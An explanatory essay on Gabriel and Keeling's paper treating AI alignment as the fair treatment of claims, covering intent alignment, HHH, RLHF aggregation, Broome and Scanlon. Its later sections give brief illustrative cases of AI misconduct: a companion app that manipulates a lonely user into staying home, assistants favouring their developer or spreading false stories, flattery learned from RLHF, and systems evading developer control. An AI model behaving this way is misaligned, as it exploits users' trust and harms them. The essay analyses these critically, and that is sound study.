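# Gabriel and Keeling's "A Matter of Principle? AI Alignment as the Fair Treatment of Claims"

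## The question of which values AI should follow, and Gabriel's 2020 answer

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems behave as they should. Most alignment research is about how to train a system to reliably pursue whatever goal its designers have in mind. *A Matter of Principle? AI Alignment as the Fair Treatment of Claims* (2025), a paper by the philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, is about what that goal should be. Two common answers are that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling argue that both give too little guidance and rest on the wrong kind of justification, and that AI systems should instead follow principles that come out of fair processes.

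The philosophy index PhilPeople lists the paper in *Philosophical Studies*, volume 182, issue 7, pages 1951–1973. Gabriel taught moral and political philosophy at Oxford and worked for the United Nations before joining DeepMind. He now leads its Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team (HEART), according to the notice for his January 2025 talk on *A Matter of Principle*. Keeling is a Staff Research Scientist at Google and a Fellow of the Institute of Philosophy at the University of London. In an earlier paper, Keeling rejected a proposal to use John Rawls's theory to settle crash dilemmas for driverless cars. Gabriel draws on the ideas of Rawls, an American political philosopher, throughout his work.

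The 2025 argument grew out of a paper Gabriel published alone in 2020. According to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, people who thought about AI risk at the time fell into two camps, one worried about a future superintelligence and the other about present harms such as biased facial recognition. Gabriel wanted to give both camps something to work on.

### Building values in, and choosing them

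Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the alignment problem into a technical question and a normative one. The technical question is how to encode values or principles in an AI system so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative question is which values or principles to encode, if any, and it would remain even if a laboratory could make a system obey any rule.

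Gabriel, however, does not think the technical problem can be cleanly separated from the choice of values, and he argues against what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the first now and load in the values later. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains an agent by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This fits well with act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness. It fits much less well with rights, which are claims that hold even when overriding them would increase total happiness, and it may be hard to guarantee that an optimiser will respect them. Kantian theories require even more, since the agent must understand what a reason is and then test it.

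In 2020 that last requirement was far beyond most artificial agents, but this part of the argument is now dated. *Justice After Identity* (2026) points out that language models can compare principles, generate counterexamples and spot inconsistent judgments. The broader warning that a design choice can make some values easier to build in than others does not depend on this example. The philosophical work therefore has to begin before the engineering is finished.

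Gabriel argues that having an AI system learn its values from people does not avoid the normative question. Inverse reinforcement learning takes roughly this approach, inferring from someone's behaviour what they are trying to achieve. But designers must still decide whose behaviour to include in the data, and whether to leave out sociopaths and on what grounds. The underlying problem is the old distinction between facts and values. What people do or believe does not settle what they ought to do, because they could be mistaken.

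In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment*, Gabriel gave the example of the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a driverless car should hit. Nearly everyone preferred fewer deaths. But as he recalled it, respondents in many parts of the world also put the lives of the affluent above those of the poor, so a car trained on their answers would learn both preferences.

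### Six things an AI system could align with

Researchers often say "human values" when they mean something else, so Gabriel separates six possible targets of alignment. He mostly considers the simplest case, one person and one AI system.

An AI aligned with instructions does what its user tells it to do. It may follow those instructions too literally, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for. Similarly, in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

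The obvious fix is for the system to follow the user's expressed intentions, doing what the user means. Gabriel thinks researchers are right to put serious effort into this. But a user can intend harm, and a system that fully understands a swindler's plan will just help carry it out more effectively. Intentions are also incomplete, and a fast-moving system may have to fill the gaps before anyone can tell it how.

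An AI system could instead infer people's revealed preferences from their behaviour, but this approach has technical and moral problems. Many different sets of goals would make the same behaviour optimal, and everyday behaviour provides little evidence of what people would prefer in rare situations such as emergencies. The moral problems are worse. An addict's behaviour reveals a preference for the drug, and some people have preferences about how their neighbours conduct their private lives. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen. People who have had little all their lives may learn to want little, and a system that served those wants would help to keep them deprived.

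Informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if rational and well informed, are free of errors caused by ignorance or bad reasoning, but they can still be malicious. On David Hume's view of rationality, a person can know all the facts, reason perfectly and still want to hurt someone. Other philosophers hold that reason also rules out worthless ends, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass, but they agree on little about which ends reason allows.

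Gabriel is more favourable to interests, meaning what is objectively good for a person. People disagree less about the value of health, security, education and friendship than about the nature of reason, and a system that promoted these goods would not help its user to self-harm. He treats respect for human interests as a rough boundary condition on acceptable AI, but not as a sufficient target for alignment. Stealing may be in a person's interest even though they are not entitled to steal, and punishing an innocent scapegoat might serve a society's interests by averting violence but would still be unjust.

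The remaining target is values, meaning that the system does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Values can cover justice, rights, animals, future generations and the natural world, which the other targets handle badly or miss. But the individual or society can be wrong about morality. A system that followed the accepted morality of a slaveholding society would have helped to maintain slavery.

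The choice of target matters even for a film recommender, an example from the Future of Life Institute interview, because recommenders with different targets can all work correctly and still suggest different things. One based on a viewer's current preferences offers endless cheap fun. One based on the person the viewer would like to be includes some art-house films. One designed to serve the viewer's interests might suggest a cooking programme, and one with a moral aim might suggest something about factory farming.

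Gabriel proposes that AI should follow principles that determine how much weight to give instructions, intentions and interests. For example, John Stuart Mill's harm principle lets people act as they wish unless they harm someone else, so a system built on it would follow its user's directions over a wide range but stop where doing so would harm others. When many people are involved, principles can also improve on adding up welfare by taking account of how badly off each person is and whether an action violates someone's rights.

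### Why not encode the true morality?

Somebody must still choose the principles. One response is to look for the correct moral theory, perhaps over a long period and with the help of advanced AI, and then build it into AI systems. Gabriel doubts that any existing theory is a good candidate, because each major Western theory either has strongly counterintuitive implications in some known case or leaves too much undetermined.

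His main argument does not depend on that doubt. It starts from what Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism: people who think freely and in good faith still disagree about what is good and right. This value pluralism is a claim about people, so one of them could still be correct. But whoever had found the truth could probably not persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone. Building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on those who still disagreed, which Gabriel thinks could lead to domination. Assigning probabilities to rival moral theories and weighing them up, as some philosophers suggest, does not solve this problem, because reasonable people will assign different probabilities.

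Gabriel reversed the case in the Future of Life Institute interview. He asked how we would want to be treated by someone alive today who already had the true theory, if we were the ones refusing it. On this view, a person may be justified in believing something without being justified in making others live by it.

The argument rests on the moral assumption that people are free and equal, which not everybody shares. Gabriel also accepts that some preferences should not count at all. When his interviewer brought up the serial killer Ted Bundy, Gabriel agreed that hard constraints apply. Any fair procedure therefore starts from some moral commitments. These fall far short of a complete moral doctrine, but the argument gives someone who denies that others are his equals no reason to accept the result.

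The problem has persisted even as training methods have improved. MINT Research's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarises an article by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov on three current methods: crowdsourcing moral judgments, training on human feedback, and giving a model a written constitution. Schuster and Kilov conclude that none of these methods gives a controversial answer enough justification or political legitimacy where reasonable people disagree.

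### Three ways to find fair principles

Gabriel therefore asks instead whether there is a fair way to decide which principles AI should follow without moral agreement. Political philosophers have long asked this about the state. They look for a narrow agreement, in which people settle on principles for one subject but can keep their wider beliefs about how to live.

One way to choose principles for AI is to look for ones people already accept. When people endorse the same principles for different reasons, they have what Rawls called an overlapping consensus. A developer could look for such a consensus within each country, and critics of American parole algorithms have in effect done so by appealing to notions of fairness basic to the criminal justice system. Gabriel thinks this works only up to a point, because some societies widely support oppressive practices, the principles of different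 societies conflict, and AI, like the internet, may be hard to divide along national borders.

So Gabriel turns to human rights. Their great strength is that African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all offer justifications for them. Campaigns for human rights have also had some success in curbing state violence. However, rights against harm have wide support but leave most decisions open, while rights to goods and services would give designers more guidance but have much less support in practice. Human rights also developed mainly to govern how states treat individuals, and it is unclear what they require of software.

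Gabriel concludes that it may be premature to say that codes of AI ethics show a consensus on values. Jobin and colleagues, whose 2019 survey Gabriel discusses, read 84 documents and found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what those words meant. The largest share of the codes came from companies, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

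The veil of ignorance is Rawls's thought experiment about what people would agree to, rather than what they agree to now. People choose principles for their society without knowing what position they will occupy in it, and in the version Gabriel uses they do not know their own moral beliefs either. The outcome is called fair because nobody can choose rules to favour themselves. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* adds that choosing principles this way has a practical advantage over ruling on cases one by one, because the public can understand and judge a stated principle more easily than a dataset of individual choices.

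Gabriel expects that people would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would want opportunities for human control. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong version of a principle against such gaps would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the worst off. Applied globally, this version would be very demanding, because no system would count as aligned until it had benefited the world's poorest people.

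The choosers need to know what kind of AI they are choosing principles for, because a personal assistant, a commercial service and a system that helps run public welfare would probably call for different ones. Gabriel sees this sensitivity to context as a strength, and I think he is right, but it meant that the method yielded rather little in 2020, when nobody knew which kind of AI would arrive.

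Social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual views into a collective decision, offers a third route. In its most mechanical form this is preference aggregation, combining many people's preferences into a single ranking. That can fail even when everyone is perfectly consistent. Suppose three voters rank three principles as follows:

- Voter 1: A, then B, then C
- Voter 2: B, then C, then A
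- Voter 3: C, then A, then B

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a circle with no top choice. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed this problem in the eighteenth century, and Kenneth Arrow later proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of seemingly mild conditions in every case. Real people are also inconsistent in their own preferences, which makes the problem harder. Someone must also decide whose preferences to include before combining them.

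Voting and public debate are better ways to choose principles than a thought experiment, and Gabriel's own summary of the work for DeepMind (2020) calls such democratic methods "more promising still". They treat people as equals. They can also supply legitimacy, which a thought experiment cannot, because people have actually endorsed the principles and do not merely have good reason to. But it is unclear whether individuals or states should vote, and in what forum. A vote over principles, like any other vote, can also produce a cycle in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Gabriel responds that no perfect system exists and that democratic design is an art.

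### What remained unsettled after 2020

Gabriel suggests combining the three approaches, and he lists the features of a good process in his conclusion. It would give no party an arbitrary advantage, produce concrete guidance, last over time, leave few gaps and include everyone willing to cooperate. It would also cope with the possibility that most people are morally wrong about something. These demands can conflict, because a process that reflects people's current beliefs more faithfully will also carry over more of their errors.

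The list also leaves three large questions open. The first is which parties count. Gabriel's discussion of targets mostly concerns one user and one system, and he raises future people and animals chiefly as open questions. The second is what designers owe to each party. Gabriel says that AI will have to manage trade-offs between different people's claims, but not what makes one claim stronger than another. The talk *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* addresses this gap using the philosopher John Broome's idea that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. The third is what makes a procedure fair. Existing agreement, impartial choice and an equal vote are different standards, and Gabriel does not say which should take priority when they conflict.

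Gabriel returned to these questions in a 2022 essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, arguing that AI systems must meet a standard of public justification when they operate in settings where norms of justice apply. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a Google DeepMind report led by Gabriel, Keeling and Arianna Manzini, considered the AI system, its developer and society as well as the user. It raised the possibility of rules that set out the scope of each party's claims. On the question of who should write them, it pointed to a fair process of social deliberation.

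The 2025 paper takes up all three questions. Gabriel and Keeling consider systems that deal with multiple parties, name the fair treatment of claims in their title, and centre their account on fair processes. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes their position as a call for procedures that include stakeholders and produce criteria sensitive to context. In 2020 Gabriel used the demand for justification mainly as a reason not to impose one true morality, but by 2025 it had also become an objection to aligning AI with intentions, or with helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

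## Why intentions, helpfulness and combined preferences are not enough

Gabriel and Keeling reject two widely used alignment targets. Intent alignment is the view that an AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave that definition in 2018, and in the same year Jan Leike and colleagues described a solution to the alignment problem as a system that behaves according to its user's intentions. Christiano's version concerns only what the system is trying to do, so an assistant that books the wrong flight by mistake can still be aligned.

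The standard "helpful, honest and harmless" comes from a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of the standard, quotes their explanation that the words were "simple and memorable" and seemed to cover most of what the researchers wanted from an aligned AI. A helpful assistant answers harmless questions efficiently, asks follow-up questions and redirects ill-informed requests. An honest one gives accurate information, including about itself, and does not pretend to have feelings. A harmless one avoids causing offence, gives no dangerous assistance and takes care with sensitive subjects.

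The two targets overlap. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used a framework similar to Askell's and held that a helpful model should follow instructions but also infer what the user intends. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose values for their models, finds the same three criteria in almost every language-model project. Applying them meant narrowing them. OpenAI's researchers could not tell what a model believes, so they measured whether its statements were true instead of whether it was honest.

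### Incomplete guidance

In the abstract of the 2025 paper, Gabriel and Keeling put the incompleteness objection in a single sentence. Broken into steps, with step 2 supplied as a reconstruction, it runs:

1. AI systems work in various domains and deal with multiple parties.
2. A target of alignment should tell a system how to act in those settings.
3. Neither human intentions nor the helpful, honest and harmless standard gives adequate guidance there.
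4. So both targets are incomplete.

Most of the dispute is about step 3. To help test it, suppose a landlord with one flat to let asks an AI assistant to look up nine applicants online and recommend one. The assistant finds a public post in which one applicant describes falling behind on rent four years ago, during an illness. Should it tell the landlord?

An intent-aligned assistant does what the landlord wants. If she has never thought about health information, her intentions don't settle the question. The assistant can ask her, but then she decides, and the applicant's side counts only as far as she happens to care about it.

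Helpfulness and honesty both favour telling the landlord about the post. Harmlessness favours leaving it out for the applicant's sake, but then the landlord could lose rent and another applicant could lose the flat. Eight people will miss out whatever the assistant does. The three terms do not specify whose loss counts as a harm, or how much weight it should have.

Gabriel and Keeling had made a fuller version of this complaint in their chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. Askell and colleagues wanted an assistant to satisfy the interests of a whole group, including its interest in not being harmed or misled. But Gabriel and Keeling reply that this does not show what to do when helping one person harms another, or when being honest would violate someone else's privacy. Goods such as helpfulness and privacy are hard to compare, and an assistant can presumably favour its own user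 to some degree. In some cases weighing these goods may be the wrong approach, because people have rights that a new technology must respect.

Gabriel and Keeling also find gaps in Askell's account when only one user is involved. A person's wishes can conflict with their long-term health, and the account gives no way of deciding which part of their well-being should come first. On this account, honesty matters mainly as a means to other things, and justice and beauty have little place. Still, Gabriel and Keeling grant that the standard has worked well for chatbots.

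Raters have to settle these conflicts during training, because they must mark one answer as better than another. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines two public collections of such ratings, including one on helpfulness and harmlessness, and shows that raters implicitly decide which principle takes priority.

The incompleteness objection is stronger against helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness than against intentions. Once the landlord has made up her mind, her intention determines what an intent-aligned assistant should do. If that guidance is still inadequate, it must be because it takes no account of the applicant, which is an objection about justification rather than incompleteness.

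### Reasons for the wrong people

The justification objection concerns the people other than its operator whom an AI system's actions affect. Gabriel and Keeling hold that the system's operation needs to be justified to these people, or "to those affected", as Gabriel put it in the notice for his 2025 talk. They have different beliefs about value, so a reason that depends on one set of beliefs will not work for all of them. (This link is a reconstruction, since the abstract mentions the disagreement without spelling it out.) Gabriel and Keeling argue that neither target adequately addresses the need to justify the system to everyone affected, and so the usual justification for each is of the wrong kind.

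Suppose the developer of the landlord's assistant completes its guidance with a rule that it must report anything an applicant has made public in the past five years. The applicant loses the flat and asks why this rule governed his application. The landlord has a reason to accept the rule because she wanted the information, and the developer has one because assistants trained this way have worked well, but neither reason applies to the applicant. Askell and colleagues' stated reason doesn't apply to him either, since it describes the wishes for an aligned AI of a group that did not include him. The rule may still be a good one, but its defenders would need a reason he could accept too, perhaps that applicants as well as landlords gain when everybody knows what a check covers.

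Human letting agents also work for landlords without having to justify their loyalty to every applicant, but they do so under housing and discrimination law, which legislators made in public. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that citizens can contact legislators, comment on draft rules and sit on juries, whereas current alignment methods, with few exceptions, give the public no meaningful role.

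Scale also matters, because the objection has much more force against a widely used model than against a tool that one landlord wrote for herself. Rental agents judge applicants differently, so an applicant who fails with one may do better with the next. If most landlords use the same model, he faces the same rule with all of them. Schuster and Kilov make a similar point about driverless cars. Some human drivers protect themselves at the expense of pedestrians, but a fleet of cars that all did so would build that risk into the transport system.

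### How the argument reaches RLHF

The 2025 abstract mentions intentions and the helpful, honest and harmless standard, but not preferences or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) similarly cites Gabriel and Keeling for fair processes and public justification, and credits the case against aggregated preferences to other authors. RLHF can train a model toward many targets, because raters can judge answers for helpfulness, harmlessness or anything else. An objection to one of those targets becomes an objection to RLHF itself only where the method combines many people's judgments into a single score.

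The method begins with human raters, who compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A separate reward model learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts the raters' choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula connecting scores to choices is:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a wider gap between the scores moves the probability towards 0 or 100%. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the theory of choice behind the formula, in which a person usually picks the option they value more but sometimes makes a mistake. The formula treats disagreement between people as though it were one person's inconsistency when it is applied to a group.

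In an invented example, a chatbot has two possible answers to a request for a joke about a religious group, and 70% of raters prefer answer A while 30% prefer B. To predict that split, the reward model must score A higher than B by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

Developers usually add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its earlier behaviour. If the model was at first equally likely to give either answer and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the optimal tuned model gives A at odds of (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1, which is about 99.98% of the time. With a weight of 1, it would give A 70% of the time, so the near-certainty comes from the optimisation and not from the raters.

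The gap is 0.85 whether the minority finds A slightly less funny than B or finds A degrading, because each rater has recorded only which answer is better, not by how much.

With more than two answers, the majority's first choice does not always win. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, RLHF with many raters is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for every other option it beats on each ballot. If 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A, then A gets 120 points and B gets 140, so B wins even though most raters put A first. A broadly acceptable answer can therefore beat the majority's favourite, but the count uses only the order of the answers, not how strongly anyone objects to them.

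In their 2024 chapter, Gabriel and Keeling warned that RLHF may let raters' preferences shape how a model treats people quite unlike the raters, especially when a company uses one model worldwide. Combining the ratings can let the majority of raters prevail and remove the variation between their perspectives. Developers also often decide privately which principles guide training. These concerns fit the 2025 objections, since a person whom an answer degrades has no reason to accept it just because most raters liked it.

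### Preferences or training methods?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' paper appeared in the same issue of *Philosophical Studies* as Gabriel and Keeling's, according to the Dutch library catalogue Digitale Bibliotheek. It argues directly against the idea that AI should satisfy preferences, whether one person's or everybody's.

The main theoretical argument for preference aggregation is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It assumes that every person and the AI system have preferences consistent enough to represent as numerical utilities, that people share the same beliefs about the facts, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The system's utility for an outcome x must then be a weighted sum of everyone's:

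U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that real people meet these conditions. Someone facing a hard choice may be unable to rank the options, and comparing one person's gain with another's loss requires a moral argument that utility theory does not provide. Raters' answers can also measure the wrong thing. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories, but this does not settle whether it should write them.

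Gabriel and Keeling propose that each AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, negotiated by the people the system affects. A driverless car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. That includes not claiming to know the best option when its user faces a hard choice, and perhaps refusing to help harm others. In the letting case, applicants would help decide what a fair tenant check involves.

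On this account, RLHF is a better method than its usual description suggests. Raters who mark one answer as more harmless are applying a standard rather than reporting what they want for themselves, so their ratings are evidence of what the standard requires. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues even count training for helpfulness and harmlessness as a step in the right direction.

Schuster and Kilov criticize the training methods more strongly. They argue that people who disagree with an AI system's moral decision can still have good reason to accept it, either because the system is likely to be right or because a legitimate procedure produced the decision. In their view, neither reason applies when a model learns from crowdsourced moral judgments.

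The argument that a crowdsourced system is likely to be right rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. But most people may share the same moral mistake. An engineer can test a face-recognition system on blurred photographs of people whose identities are known, but there is no comparable check for a moral controversy. Crowdsourcing is also not much like an election, because participants do not deliberate together or know what policy their answers will produce. Schuster and Kilov argue that RLHF has the same problems.

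Constitutional AI looks more promising. Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose a model's written principles, and they cast 38,252 votes. Schuster and Kilov grant that a deliberative vote could give people good reason to accept the principles, but not to accept everything a model then learns from them. Suppose the public voted to put the common good first, and a system advising judges then recommended long prison sentences for minor drug offences. The voters could not have foreseen this, and even afterwards they could not fully understand how the model reached it.

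That argument also applies to Gabriel and Keeling's proposal and to the negotiated standards of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, because a model might apply even fairly chosen principles in ways that the people who chose them would not recognise. Schuster and Kilov would put more effort into holding AI accountable afterwards, through democratic oversight and reasons that people can contest.

### What defenders can reply

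Defenders of intent alignment can say that it was only meant to be narrow. Christiano's definition covers the technical problem of getting a system to try to do what somebody wants, and leaves whose wants should count to politics and law. This is an accurate account of the definition, and fair principles would be little use in a system that nobody could steer. But a developer cannot wait for politics and law to settle that question before releasing a product. If its assistant serves only the operator in the meantime, it already favors the operator, such as a landlord, over other people it affects, such as tenants.

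Preference methods can also do better than they do in the 70 to 30 example. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves think that learning preferences is adequate for limited tasks such as planning a trip, where people know how to trade cost against comfort. For contested subjects, developers could give more weight to the raters whom a harm would affect most, or give some people a veto, as copyright holders might have over copies of their work. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes a rule called maximum equal approval. It considers answers that the same percentage of people on each side of a debate find fair to their view, and favours the one with the highest percentage. An answer that half of each side accepted would beat one that pleased only the larger group. These methods take the minority into account, but someone still has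 to decide, on grounds other than the ratings, which groups count as sides and who gets a veto.

Developers can add that their rules now go far beyond three words. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One* describes the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 as eighty pages of careful reasoning. Another online essay, *Constitutional AI Alignment*, praises it for explaining how and why Anthropic made many of its decisions. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out whose instructions take priority. An eighty-page document has room for detailed rules about people who are not users, and such rules could answer much of the incompleteness objection.

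They would do less to answer the justification objection, because the company that trains the model also writes the rules. Anthropic said of an earlier constitution that it "highlights the outsized role we as developers play" in choosing a model's values. Publishing the reasons helps, since the rejected applicant can read them and argue back, but the company still decides whether his argument changes anything.

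## What a claim is, and how AI can wrong one party to favour another

Neither the abstract of Gabriel and Keeling's 2025 paper nor *Value Alignment*, their 2024 chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, defines "claim". In the chapter, they write that an aligned assistant satisfies the moral claims of the relevant parties, and so does not disproportionately favour one of them at another's expense.

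On the most natural reading, a claim is something owed to a particular party by whoever decides how an AI system behaves. This reading is a reconstruction, but it fits the case of the applicant who lost the flat because of an old post about his illness. He can complain that the assistant's developer denied him something he was due, even if the landlord's choice left the world no worse overall.

### Who has claims, and to what

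Gabriel and Keeling hold that alignment should benefit parties with moral standing, meaning those who matter morally for their own sake. They assume the AI assistants they discuss lack moral standing, so a user who uses an assistant for a purpose it was not built for does not wrong it. Users and non-users both have moral standing. "Society" may also include other societies, animals, the environment and future generations, but Gabriel and Keeling leave the claims of these groups for later work.

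The developer's position is less clear. Gabriel and Keeling imagine a product with privacy protections so strong that the company cannot make money from it. They say the product might still be aligned, just not commercially viable. So although a developer has an interest in revenue, it apparently has no claim to revenue that an aligned system must satisfy.

That example separates interests from claims, and the letting case also separates claims from preferences and rights. All nine applicants would prefer to get the flat, but that preference does not mean the landlord owes it to any of them. A flat near a hospital might be in the interest of an applicant with a chronic illness, yet the landlord would not usually wrong him by choosing someone else. He could plausibly claim, though, that the assistant should judge him on the same basis as the other eight. A right is firmer than a claim. If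 he has a right to keep his medical history out of the decision, any rent the landlord might lose does not count against it.

Gabriel and Keeling use "claim" in more than one sense. When they discuss privacy, they contrast respecting rights with weighing claims, which suggests that other people's claims can outweigh a claim but not a right. But their description of an aligned assistant mentions only claims, so there "claim" has to include rights too.

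### Broome's shares and Scanlon's objections

An AI developer that knew what claims people had could apply John Broome's rule of satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Wintein and Heilmann explain in *How to be absolutely fair Part I* (2024) that, for Broome, a claim is a duty owed to the person herself, so it differs from both a general reason to do good and an absolute constraint on action.

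Claims have an amount as well as a strength. Suppose Romeo owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60, but has only 40 left. The two claims are equally strong, because he promised to repay both men, so he should pay 10 and 30 and satisfy half of each. In another of Wintein and Heilmann's examples, Anna has worked one day a week on a joint project and Beta three, and the project is worth 20. Each has a claim to a share of the whole 20, but Beta's claim is three times as strong, so Anna should get 5 and Beta 15. In symbols, if someone with a claim of amount a and strength w receives g, then fairness requires this quantity to be the same for everyone:

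(g / a) / w

The rule is purely comparative, so Romeo would be just as fair to his creditors if he paid them 5 and 15 and kept the rest. Christian Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, quotes Broome accepting that people with equal claims can be treated with perfect fairness even if they all get nothing. Broome thinks claims ought to be satisfied, but for reasons other than fairness.

An AI system that failed everybody equally would therefore be fair on Broome's theory. Wintein and Heilmann change the theory by adding absolute claims, such as debts, which must be satisfied in full whatever anyone else receives. When this conflicts with satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, satisfying absolute claims as far as possible takes priority. Gabriel and Keeling would need something similar, because they also count a system as misaligned when it harms people and benefits nobody.

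A flat raises a further problem because nine applicants cannot share it. The talk *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* argues that AI decision systems need some randomness. One way to supply it is a weighted lottery, in which three applicants with claims of strength 3, 2 and 1 would have chances of a half, a third and a sixth. A lottery is most attractive when many landlords use the same model, because an applicant whom the model always ranks second would otherwise never get a home. But nobody has a scale for comparing the claim of a family living in a hostel with that of a nurse who works nearby, so any set of weights would be hard to defend.

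T. M. Scanlon's theory does not require such a scale. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Each person objects to a proposed principle on their own behalf, and we compare that objection with each other individual's objection to the alternatives, without adding up small objections from many people. In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician at a television station is trapped under equipment and receiving painful shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. The station should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer's disappointment is as serious as his pain.

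Scanlon's test gives a different result from RLHF in the earlier example, where 70% of raters liked a joke about a religious group. The test compares the objection of one person whom the joke degrades with the objection of one person who would miss a laugh, so the share of raters on each side doesn't matter.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* discusses Gabriel and Keeling's view alongside AI proposals that follow Scanlon in looking for norms that diverse stakeholders would endorse. The two fit well together, since both concern principles that people with different outlooks could accept. However, Scanlon's test deals poorly with one of Gabriel and Keeling's worries, that developers may favour users over non-users, especially when the harm is spread thinly over many people. Suppose an assistant gets its user a medical appointment a week early by making a million other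 people wait a minute longer. None of them has an objection as strong as the user's. Wintein and Heilmann's view would handle this case better, because it allows a group to have a claim that none of its members has alone.

### Four parties and eight kinds of misalignment

Korinek and Balwit (2022) had already asked whose goals an aligned system should serve. In *Aligned with Whom*, they distinguish direct alignment, which concerns whether a system achieves its operator's goals, from social alignment, which also considers its effects on other people. Gabriel and Keeling distinguish four parties, and hold that alignment concerns the AI system, the user, the developer and society together. The company that builds an assistant and the person who uses it often want different things, and the assistant may pursue goals that neither of them intended.

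Their 2024 chapter lists eight forms of misalignment. It describes each one only briefly, so most of these examples are invented:

1. **The AI system over the user.** A recommender steers viewers towards tastes that it can satisfy more easily.
2. **The AI system over society.** An assistant trained to win arguments supplies its user with false stories, and the user spreads them.
3. **The user over society.** Someone has an assistant send thousands of letters to a public consultation under different names.
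4. **The developer over the user.** A shopping assistant recommends its maker's products when cheaper ones would suit the user better.
5. **The developer over society.** A company skips safety tests to release a model before its rivals.
6. **Society over the user.** A government makes an assistant report harmless questions about encryption in the name of national security.
7. **Harm to the user that benefits nobody.** A software fault makes a medical assistant recommend the wrong dose.
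8. **Harm to society that benefits nobody.** A tool for allocating welfare payments treats one group unfairly, and no other party gains.

The 2025 paper also numbers its types. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, reports that Type 4 covers systems that advance the developer's interests at the user's expense, which is also the fourth item on the 2024 list. Lange gives no other number, so it is only an inference that the remaining types match. According to Lange, Gabriel and Keeling observe that the usual framings of alignment have tended to leave out Type 4. Type 4 is therefore probably one of the "hitherto underappreciated" failures Gabriel mentioned in an abstract for a talk on the paper.

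There are twelve ways to favour one of the four parties over another, and the 2024 list includes six. Gabriel and Keeling explain two of the omissions. Favouring the user over the developer may just be bad business, and favouring the user over the AI system wrongs nobody if the system has no moral standing. The same reasoning explains why the list omits favouring the developer or society over the system.

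Gabriel and Keeling do not discuss a system that favours itself over its developer. This omission is surprising, because AI safety researchers worry a great deal about systems that evade their developers' control. They could reply that such a system is bad mainly because it endangers users and society, dangers the first two types already cover. Gabriel and Keeling also do not say whether avoiding all eight failures is enough to make a system aligned, or whether alignment also requires some positive good.

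### A companion app tuned for time

In an invented example, a developer trains a companion app to maximise the minutes people spend in it. A woman who has just moved to a new city downloads it for some company while she makes friends. Over five months, she goes from talking to it for twenty minutes a day to three hours a night. When she mentions that a colleague has invited her to dinner, the app says that it will miss her and that she has seemed tired lately, and she stays in.

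The user has an interest in sleep and friendship. She also has a plausible claim that the app not exploit the trust it has encouraged, and perhaps a claim to know what its developer trained it to do. The developer has a legitimate interest in revenue, but no claim to earn it by keeping her at home. The app has no claims if it lacks moral standing. The colleague has only a preference for her company. Society might also have a claim if millions of people withdrew in the same way.

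This is Type 4, because the developer gains and the user loses. The classification depends on who benefits as well as what the system did, so the same behaviour could be another type if somebody else gained. Lange points out that RLHF can produce flattery even when the company's revenue does not depend on attention, because raters tend to reward answers that agree with them. An app that used flattery to keep people using it but earned its developer nothing would be closer to Type 1 or Type 7.

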